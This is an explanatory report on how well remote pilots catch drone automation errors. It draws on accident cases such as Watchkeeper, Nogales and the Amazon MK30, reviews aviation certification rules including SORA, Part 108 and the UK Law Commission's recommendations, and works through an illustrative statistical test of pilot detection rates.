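The loss of Watchkeeper WK042 in February 2017 shows how little a supervisor can do when the computer alone moves the flying controls. The Cambrian News reports that investigators found moisture in a pitot sensor, which measures airspeed, had made the automated flight systems malfunction, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea. The Defence Safety Authority gives the flight control software the second-highest of four safety ratings, but careful software design does not guarantee correct sensor data.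 Under the FAA's definitions, moving Watchkeeper's flying controls directly would count as autonomous, because the pilot cannot do it.

Investigators put only part of the responsibility on the crews. According to Janes, after two crashes in 2017 the former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised the manufacturer and the ministry for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked and for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper".

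### Whether the level predicted the failure

Each accident falls mainly into one class. The levels in the table are estimates based on how each aircraft worked.

| Accident | Class | Time budget | Estimated JARUS level | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MK30, Oregon | No person able to act | Under 4 seconds | 4 or 5 (landing) | Whether a second sensor must confirm the landing |
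| MK30, Arizona | Undetected error | At least 109 minutes for the company; seconds for a remote pilot | 4 (obstacle avoidance) | How old the obstacle information is |
| Predator B, Nogales | Detected too late | About 2 minutes | 1 (fuel), 2 (flight path) | What happens when control changes consoles |
| Watchkeeper WK050 | Correct automation overruled | None needed: waiting was safe | 3 (landing) | How much harm a needless intervention can do |

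The levels of autonomy were a reasonably good guide to who would have to deal with a problem, but not to what would go wrong. A higher level did not consistently mean more or less danger from human mistakes. A regulator who knew only the levels would have had no reason to ask about squat switches, crane scans or identical levers.

The level of autonomy can also change during a failure. In January 2018, a small Aeryon Skyranger over Brixton, London, met winds above its limits and could not hold its position. According to the AAIB, the UK's air accident investigators, a software error then commanded it to land away from its home position. On the way down it lost its link, probably because a five-storey building blocked the signal, so the remote pilot could no longer supervise it. It then hit a tree.

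### Errors that never became accidents

Accident reports cover errors that nobody corrected and needless interventions that did harm. They rarely include errors that a pilot caught, so they cannot provide a detection rate. If a fleet loses five aircraft to uncorrected errors, the five accident reports could be identical whether the pilots caught 5 of 10 dangerous errors (50%) or 495 of 500 (99%).

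Nogales is a partial exception because the control station had a log of console failures. It listed 16 lockups since 12 December 2005. The aircraft had survived all the earlier ones, so crews could evidently deal with a frozen console most of the time. But a frozen screen is easy to see, so the log doesn't show how often crews noticed less obvious errors. It also didn't record what caused the lockups.

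Accident investigators may not examine small incidents. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, after a delivery and then made what Amazon called a "safe contingent landing". Amazon reported the incident and the FAA looked into it, but FLYING reports that the NTSB classified it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. A flight like this could be as useful as a crash for measuring error detection, because something went wrong and the drone still landed safely.

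After the Nogales accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require operators of unmanned aircraft to report, within 30 days, all incidents and malfunctions that affect safety. Such reports would include more of the errors that pilots caught. They would still omit harmless errors that nobody noticed, unless someone also checked the recorded flight data.

Even a full investigation may not be published in full. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the WK050 report, it removed some passages to protect a contractor's technical details and others to protect relations with allies. Outsiders may need such technical details to work out why the automation acted as it did.

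### Judging a crew after the outcome is known

Investigators know which warning mattered and how the flight ended, while the crew had to interpret several signals at once. In the Nogales log, the engine-out warning appears four seconds after the fuel cut, so the connection looks obvious. The pilot had just dealt with one frozen console and apparently thought the other had frozen too. That explained most of what he saw, and because the alarm used the same tone for every fault, he had little reason to reconsider.

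FlightGlobal, citing preliminary NTSB information, reported that operator error had caused the Nogales crash. The NTSB's final brief also began with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but it added the absence of the required instructor, repeated and unresolved lockups, and inadequate maintenance and oversight. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B, and his training records listed no specific training in switching consoles. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which had no lever that needed to be matched between consoles. The crash did involve operator error, but replacing the pilot would not have fixed most of these problems.

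Hindsight is a particular problem in the WK050 case because the main finding depends on what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing, which the pilot didn't know when deciding. Suppose a crash among people would be 100 times as bad as losing the aircraft, and cutting the engine would certainly prevent it. The pilot should then cut the engine if the chance of such a crash is above 1%, even though this will usually destroy an aircraft that would have been fine. In reality, cutting the engine didn't remove the danger, since the aircraft still glided across a road and crashed less than a mile from a school where pupils were holding a sports day.

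A simulator could test the decision more fairly. Researchers could show other Watchkeeper crews the same late landing and sudden climb, sometimes as part of a safe go-around and sometimes as a real loss of control, without telling them which. If most crews cut the engine during the safe go-arounds too, the fault is more likely to lie in the display or the training than in one pilot's judgement.

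## What current rules assume about the remote pilot

A regulator has to decide before the first flight how much to expect of a crew. A rule can require that the remote pilot be able to intervene, that the pilot monitor the flight, or that someone demonstrate how often pilots detect errors. Most of the rules below require the ability to intervene in some form, and several require monitoring, but none sets a minimum detection rate.

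### Credit for crew action

Engineers who certify a large aeroplane list its possible failures and rank each by how severe its effects would be. The rule for this work is 25.1309 in both the US and the EU, and the FAA and EASA guidance on it gives a maximum acceptable average frequency for each rank.

| Rank | Typical effect | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
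| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion flight hours |

A failure's rank depends partly on how the crew responds. The guidance lets engineers assume the crew will respond correctly if they have clear information and enough time, and need no exceptional skill or strength. For example, an autopilot fault that pitches the nose down might be catastrophic if nobody reacts, but only major if the crew disconnects the autopilot and levels off.

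Taking this credit means assuming that dc is 1 in the earlier formula for residual errors, r = e(1 − dc). According to the guidance, calculating the probability of a crew error isn't feasible, so engineers either assume the crew will respond correctly or take no credit for the response.

If this assumption moves the autopilot fault from catastrophic to major, the fault's permitted frequency rises by a factor of 10,000. Suppose the fault then occurs once in 100,000 hours, and every fault the crew fails to correct destroys the aeroplane. The crew would have to correct 99.99% of these faults to stay within the limit of one crash in a billion hours. If they corrected 90%, there would be one crash in a million hours, a thousand times the limit.

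Boeing relied on this kind of credit for the 737 MAX. It classified an unwanted activation of MCAS, software that pushes the nose down, as a "major" hazard in normal flight because it expected pilots to recognise and counter the activation quickly. In 2018 and 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail surface but not the alerts that the same sensor fault would set off. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the pilots on the accident flights.

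A companion rule, 25.1302, deals mainly with the crew's own errors. Equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the mistakes crews commonly make with it. Manufacturers can show compliance through analyses, comparisons with earlier designs, simulator sessions and flight tests. A simulator session may well expose a confusing display, but the rule doesn't specify what share of automation errors the pilots must catch.

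### How far these rules reach unmanned aircraft

Both rules are for large aeroplanes with a crew on board, so neither binds makers of small drones. However, JARUS, the group of regulators behind the six-level scale, has adapted the severity ranks to remotely piloted aircraft, with target frequencies that depend on the class of aircraft.

The rules are less clear about what a manufacturer must do to certify a larger unmanned aircraft. The UK has no certification specifications for unmanned aircraft, according to *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of a review by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales. The law instead refers to the "applicable" requirements of three existing airworthiness regulations, without making clear which apply. An amendment to the international airworthiness standards, expected to apply from 26 November 2026, covers remotely piloted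 aircraft. The Law Commission understands that the UK intends to implement it.

Even where the method applies, relying on the pilot to respond to a failure is harder to justify when the pilot is remote. A remote pilot has fewer cues than a crew on board, and the link delay leaves less time to respond. An engineer who copies an assumption about crew response from a manned aircraft could therefore rate a failure as less severe than it is.

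### The SORA risk assessment

Many drone operators use a different method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS developed. EU law requires a risk assessment for operations that are too risky for the basic drone rules but do not need full certification, and SORA is EASA's standard method for it. The operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and combines the two into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. The higher the SAIL, the more thoroughly the operator must meet a list of 24 safety objectives.

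JARUS's guide to these objectives (2019) separates a measure's integrity (how much safety it adds) from its assurance (how the applicant proves it). Together they make up the measure's robustness, which can be low, medium or high. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023) specifies the robustness each objective needs at each SAIL. Four objectives are particularly relevant to automation errors.

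| Objective | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: safe and reliable design | Optional | Optional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 9: crew able to handle technical problems | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 19: safe recovery from human error | Optional | Optional | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 20: evaluation of the human-machine interface | Optional | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

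These levels come from version 2.0 of SORA. JARUS released version 2.5 in 2024, so some details may differ for a new applicant.

Objective 19 is mostly about mistakes by anyone involved in the operation, such as loading a payload badly or forgetting to extend an antenna mast, rather than automation errors that people miss. The operator needs checklists and training to prevent or correct these mistakes, and the aircraft needs features that catch them, such as safety pins, prompts that the pilot must acknowledge, or fuel monitoring. Overlooking a frozen obstacle map is a human error too, so an applicant could include it, but the objective doesn't specifically require that.

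Under Objective 20, the control station's displays and controls must be clear and concise, and must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to dangerous errors. This standard is the same at every level of robustness, and only the required evidence changes.

| Assurance | 19: checklists and procedures | 19: training | 19: design features | 20: interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The operator declares them adequate | The operator declares the training and has evidence of it | The applicant declares that they meet the standard, with or without evidence | The applicant evaluates the interface by inspection or analysis |
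| Medium | They meet a standard the authority accepts, and flight tests or a valid simulation prove them adequate | There is a syllabus, with theory and practice based on competency | The applicant has evidence, such as tests, analysis, simulation or experience in operation | The evaluation uses demonstrations or simulations |
| High | As for medium, but the tests cover all flight conditions or are conservative, and a third party validates them | A third party validates the syllabus and checks the crew's competence | A third party validates the claim | As for medium, with a third party as witness |

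The training column follows SORA's separate training objectives, which can be stricter than objective 19. At SAIL III, for example, SORA requires low robustness for objective 19 but medium robustness for training to handle abnormal situations.

Objective 20 requires the applicant to evaluate the interface through demonstration or simulation only at medium assurance or higher, and even then it sets no minimum number of pilots and no pass mark. If five pilots each faced one silent failure and all five caught it, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is above about 55%, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. A demonstration could also show that the display is clear without including any silent failures.

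At the lower levels, SAIL I to III, EASA allows the national authority to accept the operator's own declaration for all the design-related objectives, including objective 20 and the design part of objective 19. At SAIL IV the aircraft should have a design verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI it should have a type certificate.

### What SORA does require about automation errors

Objective 5 deals with technical failures more directly. At low integrity, the design must minimise hazards from failures that are likely to occur at least once in the aircraft's life. At medium integrity, the applicant must also have a strategy for detecting, announcing and managing any failure that would lead to a hazard. High integrity adds limits on how often major, hazardous and catastrophic failures may occur, similar to the limits for large aeroplanes.

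The detection strategy could use a run-time monitor, an alarm or a pilot watching the screen. If it depends on the pilot, the safety case needs to show that pilots will notice the failure, but objective 5 does not specify a detection rate. The strategy is required only from SAIL IV, so a drone at SAIL III can fly without one.

SORA's clearest duty to monitor concerns the command link. Under objective 6, the remote pilot must have the means to monitor the link's performance continuously and must ensure that it remains good enough for the operation. This monitoring doesn't help when a working link transmits a wrong altimeter reading. Under objective 17, on fitness to operate, operators may consider duty times, regular breaks and handover procedures to keep the crew vigilant. At medium robustness they must define duty and rest times, though a rested pilot can still miss errors.

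SORA sets numerical targets for some outcomes. For example, when a drone flies next to crowds, its chance of leaving the permitted volume of airspace should be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and test data or analysis should support the claim. A manufacturer could meet this target with an automatic system that ends the flight at the boundary. SORA sets no comparable target for how reliably a person must notice an error while the drone is still inside the boundary.

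SORA also does not always require a pilot who can intervene. Objective 18 calls for automatic protection against control inputs that would take the aircraft beyond its limits, but the objective does not apply if the applicant shows that the pilot is not in the loop.

Suppose the medicine drone from the earlier example flies to the clinic at SAIL III. The pilot must monitor the link and have medium-level training for technical problems. The operator can evaluate the map and camera display by inspection, and the authority may accept the operator's declaration that the result is satisfactory. Nobody has to test whether the pilot would notice a crane that the software had missed, although the drone's obstacle avoidance depends on the pilot noticing it.

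### Autonomous operation in EU and UK law

SORA's requirements vary with risk, but the legal definition of autonomy is binary. EU and UK law both define an autonomous operation as one in which the unmanned aircraft flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. If the pilot can intervene, the operation is remotely piloted, however much of it is automated.

When an unmanned aircraft flies automatically, the law defines the remote pilot as someone who both monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. This definition refers only to the aircraft's course, not to everything that can go wrong, and it doesn't require the monitoring to be effective.

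Newman considers an operation autonomous if the pilot could intervene but isn't watching. Under the legal definition, however, a pilot who looks away for a minute probably still counts as able to intervene, so the operation remains remotely piloted. The legal definition is easier to enforce, but it means that poor supervision doesn't change an operation's legal status.

A lost link raises a similar problem, because the pilot can't intervene until it returns. EASA's guidance resolves this by excluding lost link and emergency procedures from the definition of autonomous operation. A drone that flies home after losing its link is still legally on a remotely piloted flight, even though nobody can correct its errors while the link is down.

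### Nawaz's case for a spectrum

Nawaz (2024), in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, calls the EU's definition of autonomy "all-or-nothing". He argues that it ignores the levels in between and doesn't reflect how complex drone operations are. In his view, the definition also makes the law slow to keep up with the technology, hinders better safety rules and conflicts with the EU's approach to AI. He proposes treating autonomy as a spectrum, and looks at how people have defined it for self-driving cars, weapons and ships.

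The Law Commission (2024) noted in its consultation that UK law does not define "highly automated" aviation. A drone that a pilot must steer for the whole flight and one that needs a pilot's attention once a week are both remotely piloted, though their pilots need very different displays and training.

A spectrum of autonomy would help regulators match technical requirements to the automation, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who is responsible after a crash. A court needs to know whether there was a pilot, and "60% autonomous" wouldn't settle that. Rules can combine a yes-or-no definition for responsibility with finer categories for technical requirements, perhaps for single tasks as in the FAA's framework.

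EASA's 2024 concept paper already divides systems that use AI into three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and level 3 systems decide and act by themselves. People can still override a system at level 3A, but not at level 3B. The level helps determine which objectives a developer has to meet, including some on explanations and on how people and AI work together.

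From November 2025 to February 2026, EASA consulted on a first set of detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. The specifications are not binding until EASA adopts them. They cover levels 1 and 2, but not the level 3A systems that a supervisor would have to override. Like the JARUS levels, EASA's AI levels don't set a detection rate.

### The Law Commission's recommendation

The Law Commission considered similar questions and came down in favour of the existing line. It published its final report on 20 May 2026, according to the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* project page. (The report's summary gives this date in one paragraph and 14 April in another, which seems to be left over from an earlier plan.)

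The Law Commission's first recommendation is to keep the current definition of a remote pilot. It acknowledges that this sets a high bar for autonomous operation and a low one for remote piloting, because any intervention by a responsible person during the flight makes that person a remote pilot. It considers the definition flexible enough to cover many kinds of automation and clear enough to show who is accountable. Most respondents to its consultation agreed.

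Some had suggested creating the role of flight supervisor for someone who oversees several automatic aircraft and intervenes only in exceptional cases. The Law Commission rejected this for now because a supervisor who can override the system already fits the definition of a remote pilot, and the two roles would be hard to tell apart. The term "remote pilot" also matches the international framework, and there is too little practical experience to define a new role for every use.

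This is a good argument about names and responsibilities, but it doesn't settle how well the supervisor would perform. For commercial air transport, the Law Commission also recommends giving the remote pilot the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander. A person could then be legally responsible for an aircraft without a realistic chance of noticing its errors. In the Oregon crashes, for example, legal authority to intervene would not have helped a pilot.

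The problem gets worse when one pilot flies several aircraft. No specific UK law forbids this outside the lowest-risk category, and the Law Commission recommends making it explicitly legal if regulators decide to authorise it. The Commission rejected a fixed limit on the number of drones per pilot. According to the full report, as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, most respondents wanted an upper limit, but most of those did not want a fixed number.

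Rejecting a single limit on drones per pilot is reasonable, because three fast drones without alerts may be harder to supervise than 20 slow ones with good alerts. But regulators still need a way to decide how many drones each pilot can safely supervise. The Law Commission wants additional safeguards and more trials to gather evidence. Those trials would be more useful if they counted the errors pilots missed as well as the flights that ended safely.

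The report also covers flights that switch between remotely piloted and autonomous phases. If the government allows them, the Law Commission recommends rules that define the conditions for switching and who is responsible before, during and after the switch. The Nogales accident, in which a transfer between two consoles cut off the engine's fuel, shows why such handovers need care.

The government was due to give an interim response by 20 November 2026, six months after publication, and a full response is due within a year of publication. The Law Commission's project page lists no response so far, and the recommendations have not themselves changed the law.

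### Part 108 in the United States

The FAA has proposed to do without a remote pilot for many flights beyond visual line of sight. *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, would add Part 108 to US aviation rules to cover drones at low altitude. Operators who already have permission to fly beyond visual line of sight mostly rely on waivers from the older Part 107.

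The proposal defines two main roles: an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of the whole operation and for training its staff, and a flight coordinator, who oversees individual flights. Neither needs an FAA pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. *part 108 explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, compares the flight coordinator to a traditional pilot in command but notes that one coordinator can monitor several drones at once.

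DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the public comments, reports that flight coordinators would intervene by giving high-level commands through the automation instead of controlling the aircraft directly. A coordinator might be able to order a drone to land or return, for example, but not to steer it around a crane by hand. Industry groups objected that this arrangement rules out traditional piloting.

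One advantage of this restriction is that a coordinator cannot make a clumsy control input. But a high-level command works only if the automation that carries it out is sound. If a drone's estimate of its position is wrong, an order to return home may send it to the wrong place. Under the FAA's four categories, steering a drone restricted in this way would be an autonomous task, because the coordinator has no means of doing it.

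The company DroneUp opposes dropping the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that lacks the rigour of established aviation jobs. At a minimum, it wants coordinators to receive training like that of specialists in air ambulance control centres. Williams's 2012 experiment suggests that flying experience can help, but a certificate doesn't show how many errors its holder will catch.

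Part 108 would limit how many aircraft a coordinator oversees but would not set a number. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) describes the limit as the number a coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. This is a better test than a fixed number, but an operator can apply it properly only by measuring how many errors coordinators miss when they oversee different numbers of aircraft. An operator who looks only at workload on uneventful days could set the limit far too high.

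The records that operators would have to keep are only partly suited to this. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* lists the required records as each flight's time, duration, route and assigned personnel, and any mechanical issues. These would show how many hours each coordinator worked, but the list does not include interventions or automation errors that had no mechanical cause.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule was not yet final in early December 2026, so the final roles and limits may differ from those in the proposal. The FAA had received about 3,100 comments by the time it reopened the comment period in January, and more than half concerned right of way between drones and other aircraft. The White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108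 Rule*).

### One pilot with twelve drones under each rule

In the earlier example, a pilot who checked 12 drones in turn had a 25% chance of noticing a silent descent in time. The table shows what each set of rules would require of that pilot if it applied to the operation.

| Rule | Ability to intervene | Duty to monitor | Demonstrated detection of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1309, system safety | Needed if engineers take credit for crew action | Assumed if they take that credit | No: engineers assume a correct response if the conditions for credit are met |
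| 25.1302, crew error | Yes, in a way that suits the task | No separate duty | No set rate, though simulator sessions may reveal problems |
| SORA 2.0 | Not for every operation | Yes, for the command link | No set rate; demonstrations or simulations of the interface from medium assurance |
| EU and UK definition of a remote pilot | Yes, at any time | Yes, for the aircraft's course | No |
| Part 108 as proposed | Yes, through high-level commands | Yes, as part of overseeing the flight | No set rate, but the number of aircraft must be safe to manage |
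| EASA's AI levels | Yes, up to level 3A | Depends on the level | No set rate |

This pilot would meet the UK definition by watching each drone's course in turn and having a working link to all of them. A SORA evaluation at SAIL IV might reveal the problem, but only if the simulation included 12 drones and an unannounced descent. Part 108's limit gives a regulator the clearest reason to object that 12 is too many, but to prove it, the regulator would still need to know that the pilot misses three out of four descents. An operator can comply with every rule in the table without measuring how many descents the pilot misses.

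## How measured error detection could be used in certification

In a safety assessment, a measured detection rate could replace the assumption that the crew will respond correctly. The FAA has remarked that traditional failure assessment omits the range of pilot behaviour, which is a good reason to make this change. Its 2025 framework also makes applicants responsible for designing systems that are safe with the pilot performance they expect. The framework calls for criteria to judge whether pilots can monitor and intervene but doesn't provide a test.

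### Choosing the pilot's tasks

Before anyone can test whether pilots catch errors, someone has to decide which errors are theirs to catch. The National Academies' *Near-Term Human-Systems Integration Challenges with UAS Automation* (2018) describes a method that the researcher Ellen Bass presented at a workshop. It aims to find the minimum function allocation, meaning the least automation with which people can do each task safely. The method has five steps:

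1. Classify the ways of dividing work between a person and automation.
2. Break the operation down into tasks.
3. Sort the tasks by type, such as planning, monitoring or control.
4. List the possible divisions of work for each type.
5. Recommend a minimum level of automation for each task.

*UAS Human Factors Control Station Design Standards* (Pankok, Bass and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to the climb, cruise, descent and approach of fixed-wing drones heavier than 55 pounds (25 kg). It gave every task to the pilot, with automatic alerts for some of the altitude and speed tasks. The same team covered landing in *Human Factors Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations* (2017). Feedback from nine specialists suggested that the pilot and a visual observer at the airport could do all the landing tasks without alerts or automatic control. The aircraft would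 need an autonomous mode only if the control link was lost.

This conclusion assumes good weather and timely, accurate information at the control station, so it doesn't apply to misleading output, which is probably the hardest kind of error to catch. The experts also disagreed about whether every drone should have automatic landing, which Bass told the workshop was one of the team's most contentious discussions. Some pilots took pride in landing by hand, but Bass asked what would happen if a gust hit the aircraft just as the link failed.

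Measured detection rates could settle part of this disagreement. Pankok and colleagues list eight arrangements for monitoring tasks. In the simplest, the display shows a current value and the pilot compares it with the target or limit. In the most automated, software makes the comparison and alerts the pilot. Researchers could test pilots with each arrangement and choose the least automated one that meets the required detection rate. Pankok and colleagues recommend simulator experiments to validate their results.

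### Approval when accident data are scarce

An assessor also needs to know which automation errors to expect. The research project on ASSURE's *Guidance for Autonomous Systems* page aimed to classify automation failures so that assessors could judge their risks. Its final report, *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), notes that data on drone hazards and accidents are scarce, and recommends PRREACH, a risk assessment method that needs little accident data. PRREACH combines the positions an aircraft could reach with maps of the hazards there, and looks for ways of controlling the aircraft that keep the risk below a limit.

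ASSURE also wants certification to reward performance demonstrated in simulation and test flights, especially for controllers based on machine learning, which are hard to verify by traditional methods. The same principle could apply to pilots who supervise the aircraft, since their error detection rate is also demonstrated performance. In both cases, though, a demonstration is good evidence only for conditions like those in the test.

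### When sensors are too poor for a pilot's decision

Automation can make a bad decision because its sensors have degraded. Costello and Xu, in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, tried to calculate when sensor errors become too large for a decision that pilots now make. They simulated an unarmed surveillance drone that tracks an approaching aircraft with an infrared sensor and a radar. The drone must withdraw when the aircraft is 20 nautical miles away and flee when it is 10 away. The aircraft may attack the drone if it reacts too late, and troops on the ground may lose the drone's support if it reacts too early.

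Each of the two sensors had errors in horizontal angle, vertical angle and range. Costello and Xu set each of the six errors to 3, 5 or 7 (degrees or nautical miles) and ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. In each run, they measured the distance between the aircraft's true position and the drone's estimate. They set limits of 800 metres at 20 miles and 400 metres at 10 miles, based on the opinions of four senior naval officers.

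They then fitted a formula that predicts this distance from the sensor errors. Its predictions were off by less than 10% on average, so they lowered the limits to 727 and 363 metres as a margin. The drone's information is good enough for the decision at 20 miles if:

727 > −528.3 + 57.4X₁ + 54.1X₂ + 4.7X₃ + 54.6X₄ + 61.4X₅ − 10.2X₆

X₁ to X₃ are the infrared sensor's horizontal, vertical and range errors, and X₄ to X₆ are the radar's. If all six errors are 5, the right side is about 582 metres and the drone passes. If all six are 7, it is about 1,026 metres and the drone fails.

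A limit like this is useful because engineers can design for it and regulators can check it. But this formula is doubtful, because the minus sign before X₆ implies that the drone's estimate improves as the radar's range error grows. This may be because every run used the same sequence of random numbers, which makes the 729 runs variations on one flight. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the simulation with different random sequences. Using the formula also requires knowing how large the sensor errors are, which is difficult when a sensor fails silently.

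### Holding software to a pilot's standard

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) proposes certifying software against the competence required of a pilot. The US Navy approves aircraft through engineering analysis but qualifies pilots largely on a commanding officer's trust that they will make good decisions when something unusual happens. To replace this trust with a specification, Costello's method breaks a pilot's task into basic requirements, checks the specification mathematically, and then tests the system in flight. Costello's example is landing a helicopter in a confined area, where one rule rejects a landing site if the wind is outside its limits.

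The test system could complete the task under controlled conditions, but not in situations its designers had not anticipated. Costello and Xu describe two flights on which a safety pilot had to take over from an autonomous helicopter because it was flying too close to trees or about to fly into them. The test team rated the two events 5 and 6 on a pilot confidence scale where lower is better. The Navy's automatic carrier landing system must score 3 or lower to be certified. The team then made the helicopter wait before moving, which gave it more time to process its sensor data, and saw no further problems of this kind.

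These results suggest that the standard used for pilots is suitable for software only where a specification can cover the task. A commander can reasonably expect a pilot who has handled several unusual situations well to handle a new one sensibly, but has less reason to expect this of software. On both helicopter flights, safety still depended on a person noticing the trees.

### An illustrative test of a supervised landing

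The following test and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the manufacturer of the medicine drone from the earlier example automates the drone's landing at the clinic. The software finds the pad and flies the descent while the pilot watches the camera feed. If something looks wrong, the pilot can press a button that makes the drone climb back to 60 metres and hover.

The manufacturer first defines the task and the operational design domain. The task starts 60 metres above the pad and ends when the motors stop. The domain is daylight without rain, wind below 8 metres per second, a marked pad, a working link and one pilot per drone. The test results apply only within these limits.

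Next, the manufacturer lists credible errors, using past accidents, test flights and an analysis of each sensor. In *Human / automation interaction accidents*, Histon and Glussich (2010) reviewed 16 landing accidents of large manned aircraft to draw lessons for unmanned ones. The list should include more than broken components. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) warns that researchers are confused about which failures are suitable for testing human responses, and that definitions can be too narrow or too broad.

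For each error, the manufacturer then calculates how long the pilot has to notice it and press the button. The drone descends at 2 metres per second and must receive the climb command by the time it reaches 8 metres. The command takes 1 second to arrive. If an error starts at 40 metres, the pilot has (40 − 8) / 2 − 1 = 15 seconds.

| Error | What the pilot can see | Time budget | Who or what must deal with it |
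|---|---|---|---|
| At 40 metres, the software mistakes a white van for the pad | The van in the middle of the camera picture | 15 s | Pilot |
| At 30 metres, the software stops correcting for wind | Sideways drift | 10 s | Pilot |
| At 20 metres, the software misses a person walking onto the pad | The person on camera | 5 s | Pilot |
| At 20 metres, the software registers a landing and stops the motors | The camera picture falling | None: the drone hits the ground after about 2 s | Second landing sensor |

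The last error resembles the Oregon crashes. No pilot could correct it, so the manufacturer has to fix it in the design before testing anyone.

In the simulator, each pilot supervises 41 deliveries over several days, at two per hour. The software lands correctly on 40 of them. On the other, which falls in the second half, the instructor inserts one of the three errors assigned to the pilot. The trial counts as a success only if the pilot presses the button in time and the drone ends up safe, so the success rate measures dc in the earlier formula, r = e(1 − dc). The 40 correct landings give the false alarm rate.

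### How many pilots the test needs

If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is pⁿ. To support a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that pilots with a true rate of only 90% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.90ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.90 ≈ 28.4

The manufacturer therefore needs 29 trials with no misses. For a rate of 99%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials. Allowing one miss requires a larger test.

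| Rate supported with 95% confidence | Trials if nobody misses | Trials if one pilot misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The manufacturer has to choose between these columns in advance, because adding 17 pilots after someone has missed an error would give the product a second chance to pass and reduce the confidence below 95%. Pilots whose true detection rate is 95% have only a 23% chance of passing the shorter test, which requires them to catch all 29 errors (0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23).

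These calculations require independent trials, which the manufacturer can't get by testing one pilot 29 times. Suppose half of all pilots watch the camera throughout the descent and catch every error, while the other half never look at it and catch none, so the true detection rate is 50%. Twenty-nine different pilots would have about one chance in 537 million of catching all 29 errors, but one pilot tested 29 times would have one chance in two.

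A pilot who has seen the drone aim for a van will probably check the next landing more carefully, so later trials would overstate how often pilots catch a first error. Each pilot should therefore face only one error, which means the test needs 29 pilots for each of the three errors, or 87 in total.

### Comparing the result with the allowed rate

Suppose the software makes these three errors at a combined rate of 0.0004 per flight hour, or one in 5,000 landings at two landings per hour. The regulator allows 0.00005 harmful events per hour. If all 87 pilots succeed, the test supports a detection rate of at least 90% for each error, so the rate of undetected errors is at most 0.0004 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.00004 per hour.

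The pilots also interrupted 35 of the 3,480 correct landings, a false alarm rate of about 1%. If one needless climb in 10,000 does harm, these interruptions add 2 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 harmful events per hour. The total is 0.000042, so the drone passes.

This result also depends on the automation's error rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than 0.0004 per hour, the manufacturer would need about 7,500 flight hours, or 15,000 landings, without any of the three errors (−ln 0.05 / 0.0004 ≈ 7,490). A computer can simulate these landings without a pilot, but the simulated camera images and winds must be realistic.

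### Errors missing from the list

No manufacturer can list every rare error. The FAA acknowledges that aircraft sometimes encounter conditions that nobody foresaw when approving them, and that the pilot then has to cope using whatever is available.

Tests could cover what the pilot sees instead of every possible cause of an error. A faulty camera, bad map data and a software bug could all make the drone descend beside the pad, and the pilot would respond to each in the same way. But this doesn't help with errors that look unlike anything in the tests. The regulator could reserve part of the allowed rate for unlisted errors and require monitoring in service. In its framework, the FAA already asks designers and operators to monitor operations for unforeseen conditions.

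For example, a fleet that makes 100,000 landings a year would have about 20 of the listed errors. After each flight, the operator could compare the touchdown point with the surveyed position of the pad and review the recorded video for people nearby. These checks would find errors the pilot missed, including those that did no harm. If the pilots caught all 20, the first year would support a detection rate of at least 86% (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86). A second year with the same results would raise this to about 93%. A regulator could start by approving only fenced pads and extend the approval as the evidence grows.

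### Pilots who expect a fault

Pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong, even if they see only one error in 20 hours. Service data also help with this problem because they come from pilots on ordinary shifts, but they are available only after the first approval.

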